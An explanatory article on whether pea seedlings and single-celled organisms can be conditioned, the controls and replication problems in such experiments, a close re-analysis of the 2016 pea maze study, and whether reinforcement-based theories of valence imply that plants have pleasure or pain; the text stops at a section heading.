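# Claimed conditioning in plants and single-celled organisms, its replication record, and the argument against defining valence by reinforcement

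## What counts as conditioning, and why does it bear on pleasure and pain?

Conditioning is a family of simple kinds of learning in which an organism changes its behaviour because certain events have occurred together in its experience, such as a bell and food, or a lever press and a food pellet. Psychologists learned most of what they know about it from dogs, rats, rabbits and pigeons. Since the early twentieth century, a smaller number of researchers have looked for it in organisms without nerve cells, including pea seedlings, the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, amoebae, slime moulds, and the single-celled *Paramecium* and *Stentor*. Some reported success, but others could not replicate their results. The dispute matters outside biology because some theories explain what makes a state pleasant or unpleasant by its role in learning from reward and punishment.

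Pea seedlings grow towards light without training. Gagliano and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported that a breeze from a fan, which at first had no effect on the seedlings, could steer their growth once it had signalled where light would appear. This is Ivan Pavlov's procedure for dogs, with light in place of food. Most people would say that the dog likes its food. If the pea has learned as the dog did, must anyone who defines pleasure by reward learning accept that the pea enjoys light?

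Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, as in pleasure or pain. The word does not imply consciousness. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, apply it to animals without assuming that the animals experience anything, and keep "feelings" for the conscious cases. Felt valence is the valence of a conscious state. A reinforcement definition of valence is any theory on which a state has valence because of its role in learning by reward and punishment. In Paul and Mendl's working definition, which belongs to this tradition, rewards induce positive affect, and a reward is anything an animal will work for. They offer this definition as a tool for research, not as a full account of what people mean by emotion.

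The argument against such definitions is a reductio, which rejects a claim because it implies something unacceptable:

> If a state has valence because of its role in learning by reward and punishment, then anything that learns this way has states with valence. Pea seedlings and single cells learn this way, but they plainly have no pleasant or unpleasant states. So valence must be something other than a role in such learning.

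The liberalism objection is that a definition is too liberal, ascribing a mental state to things that plainly lack it. Whether peas and cells learn in the relevant way is an experimental question, and it is harder to answer than it looks because many things besides learning can make an organism respond to a cue it used to ignore.

### The kinds of learning

Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, define learning as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that depends on its experience. They concede that this definition is too broad, since it includes maturation and temporary shifts in motivation. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, rule out changes due to development, fatigue, sensory adaptation and daily rhythms. These exclusions matter for seedlings, because a seedling will behave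 differently after a week regardless of how it is treated.

In habituation, the simplest case, a response weakens as a harmless stimulus recurs. EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization* gives the example of a young bird that has to learn that a falling leaf is not a descending predator. A bird that stops reacting to leaves but still reacts to hawks has habituated, while one that stops reacting to both may just be tired. The 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, therefore excludes sensory and muscle fatigue.

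In sensitisation, by contrast, an organism becomes more responsive in general after a strong stimulus, without having linked any two stimuli. EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization* gives the examples of people who become more sensitive to soft sounds just after hearing a gunshot, and a laboratory animal that reacts more to a light touch just after an electric shock. The animal reacts more even though the touch does not signal the shock.

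In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral stimulus comes to evoke a response because it has been paired with a stimulus that already evokes one. Food makes a dog salivate without training, so food is the unconditioned stimulus (US). A bell doesn't at first, but if it rings before each feeding, the dog will come to salivate at the bell, which is now a conditioned stimulus (CS).

Instrumental learning is a change in behaviour caused by its consequences. Mallatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, give the usual example of a rat that presses a lever by accident, gets food, and after a few accidents presses it on purpose. The rat's food depends on pressing the lever, unlike the food given to Pavlov's dog, which arrives whether or not the dog salivates.

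### What an experiment has to rule out

A recent experiment on flatworms is a good worked example, partly because it failed. Flatworms have a brain of some 10,000 to 12,000 neurons, and in the 1950s and 1960s several laboratories reported that they could condition the worms to contract at a light by following the light with a shock. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, recreated one of these experiments. They gave twelve worms 125 trials of a three-second light, with a shock overlapping its last second. Even if the worms had come to contract at the light before the shock began, an experimenter would still have had to deal with the following problems.

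| Rival explanation | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitisation | Shocks leave the worm so jumpy that it contracts at anything | Unpaired control: the same lights and shocks, but apart in time |
| Pseudo-conditioning | After a run of shocks alone, a new cue evokes a shock-like response | US alone, then a first test with the cue; or the unpaired control |
| Innate response to the cue | The worm contracts at light anyway | CS alone, before training or in a separate group |
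| Traces in the surroundings | Slime, food or chemical by-products in the dish change behaviour | The same stimuli, unpaired, in the same kind of dish; a test in fresh surroundings |
| Fatigue | A worn-out animal stops responding and seems to have habituated | A test for recovery of the response after a different stimulus |
| The observer's hopes | The scorer sees the movement that the hypothesis predicts | Blind scoring |

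Sensitisation and pseudo-conditioning overlap, and researchers use the terms loosely. Kelso and colleagues, for example, call their unpaired worms the "pseudoconditioning" group and use them to check for sensitisation. In both cases the shock alone changes the response, without any learned link between light and shock.

A CS-alone control is needed because responses to a cue can increase without any pairing. In a separate assay, Kelso and colleagues showed 36 worms the light and never shocked them. The worms responded on 11.8% of trials the first day and 17.5% the second, a statistically significant rise. Without controls, such a rise in a trained group could easily have been mistaken for learning. A cue can also start out as a weak version of the US. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier describe a possible experiment in which a light touch, which already partly closes a *Mimosa* leaflet, comes before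 a hard touch that closes it fully. If the light touch later closes the leaflet fully, the change is called alpha conditioning, and psychologists disagree about whether it counts as Pavlovian conditioning. The pea experimenters checked their cue in a pilot. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) reports that the plants grew into the arms of a Y-shaped maze at random when both arms had lights and one had a fan.

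None of the standard controls isolates the effect of pairing, as Rescorla (1967) explained in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*. A CS-alone group has never received the shock, so it differs from the trained group in more than the pairing. A US-alone group first encounters the cue at the test, when the trained group has already encountered it many times. An unpaired control avoids both problems by presenting the cue and the shock separately, but if the shock never follows the light, the light can become a signal of safety. Rescorla and LoLordo had found this effect in dogs that were already working to avoid shocks. A tone previously presented separately from shocks made the dogs work less, while a tone previously presented without any shocks had little effect.

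So a difference between a trained and an unpaired group could come from learning in either group. The organism's usual behaviour often shows which. Julia Notar, then a doctoral student at Duke University, fed eight brittle stars (relatives of starfish, with neurons but no brain) during half an hour of darkness, and fed another eight a few hours later in the light. After two weeks, the first group came out when the lights dimmed and the second mostly stayed hidden, according to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*. Brittle stars hide most of the time anyway, so the first group's behaviour needs explaining, although the second group might have learned that darkness means no food. An unpaired group that learned "no food now" would complicate the comparison, but it would still be evidence that the organism can learn an association.

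Rescorla's remedy was to schedule the two stimuli independently, so that they sometimes coincide by chance and the cue carries no information. Behind it lies a different idea of what the animal learns. Compare the probability of the US given the cue, $P(\mathrm{US}\mid\mathrm{CS})$, with its probability in the cue's absence, $P(\mathrm{US}\mid\text{no CS})$. If the first is higher, the cue predicts the US; if it is lower, the cue predicts that the US will stay away; if the two are equal, there is nothing to learn, however many pairings occur. Rescorla tested this on dogs too. One group got tones and shocks at random. For the other he ran the same schedule but let a shock through only in the 30 seconds after a tone began, which gave these dogs at least as many pairings. Only they came to fear the tone. (Random schedules are not a perfect baseline either, since later experiments suggested that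 they can produce some associative learning of their own.)

*Learning Outside the Brain* (Gunawardena, 2022) describes a result that also supports this view. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts the US, a second cue presented alongside the first may never come to trigger a response, although the US follows it every time. Animals seem to learn from a cue only when it is informative, not whenever it coincides with the US. Whether single cells can do anything this sophisticated is an open question, as Gershman and colleagues say, and a cell could pass the unpaired control without this ability. The term "Pavlovian conditioning" therefore covers a fairly wide range of abilities.

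Traces left in the surroundings are a particular concern in experiments on small organisms, which live among the substances they release. Critics of early experiments that used shock and heat on *Paramecium* suggested that the treatment had changed the chemistry of the water. Flatworms leave slime, which older research had found improved their performance, so Kelso and colleagues let about twenty other worms crawl over the trough before each day's session.

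An observer then has to decide what the organism did. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* says that expectation biases observers most when the behaviour is ill-defined, hard to see and a matter of judgement, and when the observer has a stake in the answer. A slight contraction in a worm meets at least the first three conditions. The usual remedy, recommended by the guidelines in *EthoCRED*, is to code the containers or videos so that the scorer cannot tell which group is which. Blinding keeps scoring errors from favouring one group, but a vague response is still hard to score. Two scorers in the flatworm study agreed on 91.92% of trials, but nearly all of that agreement came from trials on which neither saw a contraction. On trials where at least one of them saw a contraction, they agreed 21.78% of the time.

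Rest is a poor way to tell habituation from fatigue, because a habituated response and a tired muscle both recover with it. The better test is to give a different stimulus that evokes the same response, and then the original one again. If the organism responds to both, it was not fatigued. Work on slime moulds relies on a version of this test in which the different stimulus is a second repellent, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*.

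### Learned, or inherited?

An organism can respond usefully to a cue without having learned anything. Plants, for example, grow towards light, which is called phototropism. The response evolved by natural selection, and a seedling shows it the first time it is exposed to light. Learning takes place within an individual's lifetime and depends on what has happened to that individual.

An inherited response can look like a learned association. The gut bacterium *E. coli* changes the activity of its genes in almost the same way when the temperature rises as when oxygen falls. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* mentions the usual explanation, that warmth and low oxygen go together in the intestines of mammals. The bacterium could be described as "expecting" low oxygen when it gets warm, much as the dog expects food, but no single bacterium had to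 learn the link if the lineage acquired it over many generations. An experimenter can distinguish learned from inherited links by choosing a pairing that the organism's ancestors were unlikely to have met, or better, by training two groups on opposite pairings. An inherited link would produce the same behaviour in both groups.

### What counts as a replication

A direct replication follows the original methods as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim with deliberately different methods. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Kelso and colleagues did both, starting with a close replication that used the same species of worm, the same kind of shock and the same unpaired control as the 1960s original. Responses had risen by about 1.4 per block of 25 trials in the original but did not rise in the replication. The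 team then used ultraviolet light, which flatworms innately avoid, first as the cue and then in place of the shock, and again found no learning.

An exact replication inherits any flaw in the original design, so an apparent effect caused by that flaw will replicate too. *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* cites a finding about cognitive dissonance that was replicated for decades despite such a flaw. When a conceptual replication succeeds, people count it in favour of the claim, but when it fails, they blame the change of method. For this reason, Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, would not call many of these studies replications. By their definition, a study is a replication only if a negative result would lower confidence in the original claim just as a positive one would raise it.

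One failed replication should often lower confidence in a result only slightly. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, point out that if an original result only just reached significance (p = .049), and its estimate of the effect was exactly right, an identical study of the same size would still miss significance about half the time. Published estimates tend to be too high, which makes a failure more likely. A replication may also fail because the effect depends on a condition that nobody knew about. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves act by releasing a chemical, but then neither he nor others could repeat the result. He had used winter frogs, and in summer the frog's heart is much less sensitive to the chemical.

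Kelso and colleagues similarly suggest that either their flatworms have changed since the 1960s or some unrecorded detail of the procedure mattered, but they cannot say which. A defender of the original result can always explain a failed replication this way. Nosek and Errington note that each such explanation narrows the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, and that the claim can eventually become too narrow to make any testable prediction.

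## Which definitions of valence imply that a learning plant or cell has it?

When Pavlov spoke of reinforcing a bell, he meant giving the dog food along with it. Later psychologists, who worked with levers and mazes, used "reinforcement" for a consequence that changes how often an animal does something. For example, pellets reinforce lever pressing if a rat presses more because pressing brings pellets. If pea seedlings learned to grow towards a fan because light had come with the breeze, the light reinforced the breeze in Pavlov's sense. The light reinforced the seedlings' growth in the later sense only if growing in a particular direction brought them light and that changed how they grew afterwards.

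The reductio is appealing partly because of this ambiguity. Suppose a philosopher says that whatever reinforces is pleasant, and a botanist says that light reinforced the pea's response to the fan. Together these claims imply that the pea finds light pleasant, but only if both speakers mean the same thing by "reinforce". They don't if the philosopher is talking about the consequences of behaviour and the botanist about pairing.

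An experimenter can test why a dog salivates at a bell by withholding food whenever it does. If the dog salivated because salivating brought it food, it should stop, since it is now fed only when it doesn't salivate. If it salivated because the bell had come with food, it may well continue, even though it loses meals.

"Negative reinforcement" is a smaller source of confusion. Psychologists normally use it to mean strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, as when a rat learns to press a lever that turns off a shock. In *Gut Reactions*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2004) calls the shock itself a negative reinforcer and counts relief from it as positive reinforcement. Calling the shock a punisher is safer.

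### Working for a reward

In *What Are Emotional States, and What Are Their Functions?*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers. Like Paul and Mendl, he counts something as a reward if an animal will work for it. A punisher is anything the animal will escape from or avoid. Rolls is defining emotion, not valence, but his definition can easily be extended to valence by calling states elicited by rewards positive and states elicited by punishers negative.

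A pea works for light in a loose sense, since it spends energy growing towards it. Rolls speaks only of animals, but excluding plants on that ground alone would avoid the reductio by stipulation. He has a better answer in his *Precis of Emotion and Decision-Making Explained* (2014), where rewards and punishers are goals, and an animal can perform almost any action to obtain a goal. A hungry rat can press a lever, run a maze or pull a chain. Its genes make food rewarding, but the rat has to find out how to get it. Elsewhere Rolls contrasts this kind of choice with fixed action patterns, such as pecking in birds.

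Phototropism looks much more like pecking. The pea inherits the response itself, bending towards light. A seedling that learned to bend towards a breeze would have acquired a new trigger for an old response, not a new way to get light. To meet Rolls's definition, a plant would have to learn a more or less arbitrary act because that act brought it light.

A definition that uses the word "goal" can require still more. According to an article on reward at EncycloReader, a reward becomes the goal of an action when the animal, as it acts, represents both the reward and the fact that the reward depends on the action. Psychologists test for this by making the reward worthless. They take a rat trained to press a lever for pellets, feed it pellets until it has had enough, then let it press the lever without delivering any. A rat that was pressing to get pellets immediately presses less, while one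 that was pressing out of habit keeps going. The equivalent test for a trained pea would be to give it all the light it could use and see whether it still grew towards the fan.

### Labels and signals inside the organism

Prinz's theory is about valence itself, and it fits the reductio's target best. He gets to it by rejecting other accounts. Valence cannot be felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, he argues, because unconscious states resembling fear are negative although nobody feels them. It cannot be a match between events and goals, because an unexpected gift pleases people who never had the goal of receiving it. Nor can it be a tendency to approach or withdraw, because anger is negative and makes people attack. (On an approach definition, a pea would have positive valence before any training, since it already grows towards light. A critic would not need a conditioning experiment to make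 the liberalism objection.)

On Prinz's account, the brain needs to keep track of which stimuli are rewarding and which are punishing, since almost any stimulus can become one or the other. It does this by attaching one of two labels, which he calls inner reinforcers, to its representations of stimuli. Evolution attached labels to some stimuli, such as food, and learning attaches them to others. The positive label works like the command "More of this!" and the negative label like "Less of this!" A state has valence if it includes one of these labels. The brain also stores these labels in memory, so when someone who once loved a chocolate soufflé thinks of ordering another, the stored label counts in favour of it.

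Prinz says that just about anything can become a reinforcer through classical (Pavlovian) conditioning, but he is describing creatures that already have labels and representations, in which conditioning spreads the labels to new stimuli. His claim is not enough for the critic's reductio, because something without labels might also be conditioned. In a pea, the breeze could come to trigger bending through a direct link from one chemical pathway to another, with no representation of light and nothing that marks light as good. To show that a pea has valence on Prinz's theory, a botanist would have to find out how the conditioning works inside the plant.

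But Prinz's defence depends on how strictly he defines a label and a representation. He identifies reinforcers as behaviourists do, by their effect on future behaviour, and adds that something inside the mind explains this effect. If any internal state with the right effect on future behaviour is a label, and any state that reliably registers a stimulus is a representation, then a single cell could have both.

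The philosopher Timothy Schroeder also looks for something inside the organism, but what he defines is desire. According to the theory in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A reward, in turn, is whatever triggers learning of this kind. Jeremy Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the learning as a comparison of two quantities: the reward that the organism expected at a given moment, $\hat r$, and the reward that it received, $r$. The difference is the prediction error:

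$$\delta = r - \hat r$$

If the reward is better than expected, $\delta$ is positive and the expectation rises, and if it is worse, the expectation falls. In the simplest version, the expectation moves by a fixed fraction of the error each time. For example, suppose the fraction is one half and a bell comes before food worth 1. A dog starts by expecting 0, so the first error is 1 and its expectation rises to 0.5. The next error is 0.5, so the expectation rises to 0.75, and then to 0.875 on the trial after that. As the food becomes fully expected, the error shrinks to nothing and learning stops.

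Learning from prediction errors explains the result that Gunawardena describes, in which an animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside it. Because the animal already expects the food, there is no error to learn from. An organism that simply linked whatever coincided would still learn about the second cue. Showing the effect in a pea or a cell would therefore be some evidence of a prediction signal, but not proof, because the organism might instead have stopped responding to anything new. Ordinary conditioning with one cue is not evidence for or against a prediction signal.

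Schroeder does not say that reward learning makes a state pleasant. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that pleasure is always conscious and reinforcement often is not, so the two must be different things. Pleasure is a conscious sensing that more of what one desires is coming about than one expected. The reward signal normally causes it, in a different part of the brain. A cell with a reward signal and nothing downstream of it would have no pleasure on this theory, but it might have a desire. (The reviewer is not persuaded by Schroeder's account of pleasure, partly because it leaves out pleasures that arrive fully expected.)

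Schroeder's encyclopedia entry grants that, on a learning-based theory, a creature that by its nature could not move or feel could still have desires, so long as it could represent and learn in the right way. The entry adds that this is likely to seem outlandish. Schroeder accepts it because he identifies desire with whatever in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire, rather than analysing the everyday idea of it. If he is right to proceed this way, the intuition that peas want nothing is weak evidence against his theory.

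The reviewer's complaint about this method resembles the problem with "reinforcement". In everyday use, a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, while in psychology it is a cause of a certain kind of learning. Schroeder needs these to be the same thing for the science of learning to reveal what desire is, and the reviewer doubts that they are.

A human case raises much the same worry as the pea. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. Most people would deny that he wants the radios on. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly can agree, because a mere disposition to act is not a reward signal. But Pober raises the case of a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right signal when he turns on radios, and at no other time. He calls the worry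 fair and leaves it for other work. Anyone who thinks this Radioman still doesn't want the radios on has a reason to reject Schroeder's theory that doesn't depend on the pea case.

### When valence comes before learning

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *On Valence* (2023) that valence helps to cause learning. On his account, valence represents how biologically good or bad something is for the organism. It represents this by degrees, much as people can see that one crowd is larger than another without counting. Its roles include guiding choices, drawing attention and driving learning. If an apple tastes better than expected, the extra pleasure raises the value that the brain has stored for apples. On this view, an animal that lost the ability to learn could still enjoy the apple, because reinforcement is an effect of pleasure rather than part of what pleasure is.

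This view may imply that a learning pea plant has valence. Carruthers remarks that researchers think valence is common to all organisms capable of evaluative learning, which he says includes "almost all living creatures". His examples are insects and snails, not plants, but the remark would also cover a *Paramecium* that learned which things were worth approaching. His account of representation is broad too. A signal represents value if it carries information about value and if that explains the signal's role in choice and learning. Some chemical inside a cell might well meet both conditions.

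Carruthers and Prinz therefore disagree less than they seem to. José Araya, in *En contra de la visión de la valencia afectiva como reforzadores internos* ("Against the view of affective valence as inner reinforcers"), treats their views as versions of one theory, on which valence is an inner signal that marks sensory representations as good or bad. If a pea that learns is a problem for Prinz, it is probably a problem for Carruthers too, and dropping the reinforcement definition would not be enough to solve the problem.

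Building feeling into the definition of valence removes the implication that a learning plant or cell has it. The philosopher Luca Barlassina, in *Valence*, says that for an experience to have valence is for it to feel pleasant or unpleasant. On that definition, a learning experiment alone could not show that a pea has valence, because it would leave open whether the pea feels anything.

### The argument, step by step

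With these theories in view, the reductio can be set out more exactly:

1. A state has valence because it plays a certain role in learning by reward and punishment, and any state that plays this role has valence.
2. Experimenters have conditioned pea seedlings or single cells.
3. Any organism that undergoes conditioning has a state that plays this role.
4. So pea seedlings or single cells have states with valence. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
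5. Any state with valence feels pleasant or unpleasant.
6. Pea seedlings and single cells feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant.
7. So premise 1 is false.

The argument is valid in the sense that premises 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 cannot all be true. The critic rejects premise 1, but each theorist can reject another premise instead. All of them can dispute premise 2 and wait for the experiments. Rolls can reject premise 3, because a conditioned organism need not act for the sake of a goal. Prinz can also reject premise 3, because conditioning need not involve a label, and he certainly rejects premise 5.

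If valence means pleasure, Schroeder does not hold premise 1. A critic could rewrite the argument to be about desire, but Schroeder could then deny that conditioning always involves representations driving a reward signal, or accept that some very simple organisms have desires. Carruthers rejects the "because" in premise 1 but seems close to accepting the rest, so he too needs to deny premise 3 or premise 5. Anyone willing to accept the consequences could also amend the definition, or deny premise 6 on the ground that plants or cells do feel.

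Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and whether it is true depends on the definition and on the kind of learning:

| Definition | Habituation | Pavlovian conditioning | Instrumental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: a state has valence if the stimulus that evokes it can reinforce a cue in Pavlov's sense | No | Yes | Not required |
| Rolls: an emotion is a state elicited by a reward or punisher, which is a goal for action | No | Not enough | Yes, if the organism acts for the reward as a goal |
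| Prinz: a state has valence if it includes an inner label attached to a representation | No | Not enough without evidence of a label | Yes, if a label produces the change in behaviour |
| Schroeder: a desire uses a representation to drive a reward signal | No | Not enough without evidence of the signal | Yes, if such a signal drives it |
| Carruthers, for contrast: valence represents value, and learning is one of its effects | No | Not enough without evidence of a value signal | Good evidence of valence, but not what valence is |

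Habituation involves no reward or punishment, and so no reinforcer. It therefore does not imply valence under any of these definitions, even if the evidence for it in single cells is perfect.

Pavlovian conditioning is enough for valence only on the loosest definition, which none of these four philosophers and scientists holds. A critic can argue that this definition is the natural reading of a slogan such as "pleasure is reinforcement", and the pea experiment is a problem for anyone who holds the slogan without saying which kind of reinforcement they mean. Rolls, Prinz and Schroeder have all said more than that. To challenge their definitions, the critic needs evidence of fairly flexible instrumental learning or of a reward signal inside the organism, and a trained preference for a fan shows neither.

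### Valence that nobody feels

Even if the critic finds such evidence, Premise 5 remains an obstacle, and theorists disagree about it more than they do about learning.

Prinz denies that valence ever has a feel of its own, even in people. When he imagines disgust, betrayal and grief and sets aside what is specific to each, he finds no common unpleasantness left over. He admits that introspection is not a strong argument. Pain is a harder case for him, because people on morphine report that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that minding it was a feeling, and that this feeling was negative valence. He replies that ordinary pain includes a kind of anxiety, an emotion with its own bodily feel, and that the anxiety is what feels bad. In the same way, much of what people call pleasantness is really joy, which consists of a positive label and a perception of changes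 in the body. So a pea with a positive label would not have joy unless it also had something like that perception.

Carruthers thinks that valence can be conscious but need not be. In his example, someone proofreading an article reads the word "island" and is suddenly thinking about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the word stirred the memory unconsciously and the memory's positive valence then brought it into consciousness, so the valence must have been present before the memory became conscious. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) summarizes his more recent work, in which he says that the reward signals the gut sends to the lower parts of the brain when it detects sugar and fat are unconscious pleasure.

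For both of them, then, "the pea has a state with positive valence" does not mean that the pea enjoys anything. The critic can drop premise 5 and insist that even unfelt valence in a pea is absurd, but that intuition is much weaker. Most people are confident that peas do not enjoy light, but few have any view on whether a pea might contain a state that marks light as something to get more of. A better objection might be that unfelt valence is not what anyone meant by pleasure. That is a serious objection to Prinz, but it would be just as serious if peas could not learn.

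Nobody appears to have published this reductio, with plants or single cells as the counterexample to Rolls, Prinz or Schroeder, although an instance may well exist. The closest published argument seems to be *Learning and Feeling*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He argues that an organism can learn without being able to feel, and that nothing slime moulds can do, however clever it looks, is grounds for concluding that they feel. He is arguing against inferring feeling from learning in general, and Prinz could accept all of it because he thinks that valence has no feel.

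## What did the 2016 pea experiment do and find?

For pea seedlings, premise 2 of the argument rests on one paper, *Learning by Association in Plants*. Monica Gagliano, then an evolutionary ecologist at the University of Western Australia, and four colleagues adapted Pavlov's procedure to the seedlings, which respond by growing and so take hours to respond rather than seconds, as a dog does.

### The maze and the training

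Each seedling grew in its own pot under a Y-shaped plastic pipe. The pipe forked 6.5 centimetres above its base, so the seedling eventually had to grow into the left or right arm. Each arm could hold a small blue light, a small fan, or both. The light was the unconditioned stimulus (US), and the breeze from the fan was the conditioned stimulus (CS).

The team tested the light and the fan in pilots. In the light pilot, they lit only one arm, always the same one, and all ten seedlings grew into it. In the fan pilot, they lit both arms and found no significant effect of the breeze on 30 seedlings (p = 0.796).

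In the main experiment, the seedlings spent three days in the dark except during three daily training sessions, which began at 09:00, 12:00 and 15:00. In each session the fan ran for 90 minutes. The light came on an hour after the fan, overlapped with it for 30 minutes, and stayed on for another 30 minutes. The team set the light's position for each session in a fixed order: left, right, left on the first day; left, right, right on the second; right, left, left on the third. Neither side was reliably lit, and the breeze was the only cue in the maze to where the light would appear next.

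A coin toss assigned each seedling to one of two groups. In one group, the fan and the light were always in the same arm, so the light appeared on the side the breeze came from. In the other, they were always in opposite arms. These opposite pairings guard against mistaking an inherited response to moving air for a learned one, since an inherited response would look the same in both groups.

In every session the light came on at its set time whatever the seedling did, so the training was purely Pavlovian.

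### The test

By the end of the third day the seedlings were about a centimetre below the fork. The team kept all 45 in the dark and ran the fan on 26 of them for three 90-minute sessions, leaving the other 19 as controls. At 09:00 the next day, 40 hours after the last light went off, two observers checked which arm each seedling had entered. The one who had not set up the test called out the arm, and the other wrote it down. Observers can see which arm of a pipe a plant is in much more easily than whether a flatworm has twitched, so biased scoring is a fairly minor worry here.

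The position of the fan on the test day mattered more. The team expected seedlings to grow towards the side where they had last had light. If the fan had pointed to that side too, a seedling that had learned nothing would have looked like a successful learner. So the team set learning against this tendency in both groups. For seedlings trained with fan and light together, they put the fan in the arm opposite the last light. For seedlings trained with fan and light apart, they put the fan in the arm where the light had last been, so that it signalled light in the other one. In both groups, then, a seedling that had learned should grow away from the last light. (One sentence in the paper's methods gives the fan's position the other way round, but it conflicts with the main text and with the schedule of sides.)

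The paper reports that 62% of the first group and 69% of the second grew as their training predicted. Each group had 13 seedlings, so the counts must be eight and nine. Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think* also gives eight of 13.

| Training | Fan on the test day | Seedlings | Grew towards the last light | Grew away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light together | Opposite the last light | 13 | 5 | 8 |
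| Fan and light together | None (controls) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fan and light apart | On the side of the last light | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Fan and light apart | None (controls) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

### Checking the statistics

The team compared each test group with its controls using Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers and can be worked out by hand. Of the 23 seedlings trained with fan and light together, 13 had a fan on the test day. Eight of the 23 grew away from the last light, and all eight were among those 13. The test is based on the probability that all eight would land in the fan group if the same eight would have grown that way with or without a fan, and chance alone decided which seedlings got one.

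There are 490,314 ways to pick eight seedlings out of 23, and 1,287 ways to pick all eight from the 13 with a fan:

$$\frac{\binom{13}{8}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{23}{8}} = \frac{1287}{490314} \approx 0.0026$$

A two-tailed test also counts any other outcome that is at least as improbable. The only one is that all eight are among the ten controls, which can happen in 45 ways and adds about 0.0001. (The next least probable outcome, one seedling with a fan and seven without, can happen in 1,560 ways, so it is slightly too likely to count.) The total is 0.0027, and the same calculation for nine of 13 against none of nine gives 0.0017, both of which match the paper.

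So the arithmetic is sound, and luck is a poor explanation of the difference between the seedlings with a fan and those without.

### Did the fan steer the seedlings or only disturb them?

Test seedlings and controls had the same training and differed only on the test day, when only the test seedlings had a fan. The small p-values are therefore good evidence that running a fan changed where the seedlings grew, but a fan could have that effect without any learning. Perhaps the moving air disrupted the seedlings' growth towards where the light had last been, and they then entered one arm or the other more or less at random.

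Kasey Markel, who later tried to repeat the experiment, calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia" in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*. It isn't far-fetched, because a breeze moves a seedling, and the 2016 paper cites evidence that auxin, a hormone that controls plant growth, may help combine signals from light and mechanical disturbance. The pilot with the fan could not have revealed the problem, because with a light in each arm, seedlings should split about evenly whether or not the breeze disturbs them.

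If the fan completely cancelled the effect of the last light, about half of the seedlings in each test group, or six or seven of 13, should have grown away from that light. The team counted eight in one group and nine in the other. With even odds, at least eight of 13 would do so about 29% of the time, and at least nine about 13% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction, the two-sided p-values are about 0.58 and 0.27. Even when the two groups are combined, the p-value for 17 of 26 is about 0.17.

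Comparing the opposite pairings gives a more direct test, which the paper does not report. Eight of the 13 seedlings trained with fan and light together grew towards the fan, compared with four of the 13 trained with them apart. This difference is in the direction expected from learning, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.24. The schedule is also a problem, because every seedling in this experiment had its last light on the left, so growing away from it always meant growing to the right. If the fan cancelled the effect of the light, any slight tendency to grow to the right would have looked like learning in both groups.

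Gagliano herself apparently first judged the results against a random split. She told the journalist Marta Zaraska that she had gone into the lab to dismantle the apparatus, thinking the experiment had found nothing. According to Zaraska, in *Garden Greenery is Brainier Than You Think*, the team had expected peas to grow into either arm at random, as researchers usually assume for animals in a maze, and had not accounted for their growth towards light. Results of 62% and 69% look like a very small effect compared with a random split, but a striking one compared with controls that all grew one way.

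Both comparisons are valid. Comparing the trained seedlings with the controls tests whether the fan changed their growth, while comparing them with a 50% chance comes closer to testing whether the fan guided their direction. The claim that peas learned depends on the second comparison, and 13 seedlings per group were too few to settle it. If a trained seedling had a 65% chance of growing in the predicted direction, an experiment of this size would usually fail to distinguish that from chance.

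The design lacked a group that had no association to learn but was tested with the fan. Seedlings in such a group could have had light and fan at unrelated times during training, like the unpaired worms in the flatworm study, or light alone. If half of them had then grown away from the last light, disruption would explain the main result, but it would be a doubtful explanation if nearly all had grown towards the light, as the undisturbed controls did. Zaraska describes a third group for which fan and light had no association, but the paper contains no such group. Its controls were trained seedlings tested without a fan. The paper proposes varying the order and spacing of the two stimuli in later work. Markel's replication added seedlings trained with light alone and tested with a fan.

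The published p-values also depend heavily on the controls all behaving alike. If five of the ten controls in the first comparison had grown each way, the same eight of 13 would have given a p-value of about 0.69. The paper calls the controls' behaviour expected, while Taiz, Alkon and colleagues call it very surprising in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. Much of the later dispute over the replication concerns this point.

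### The time of day

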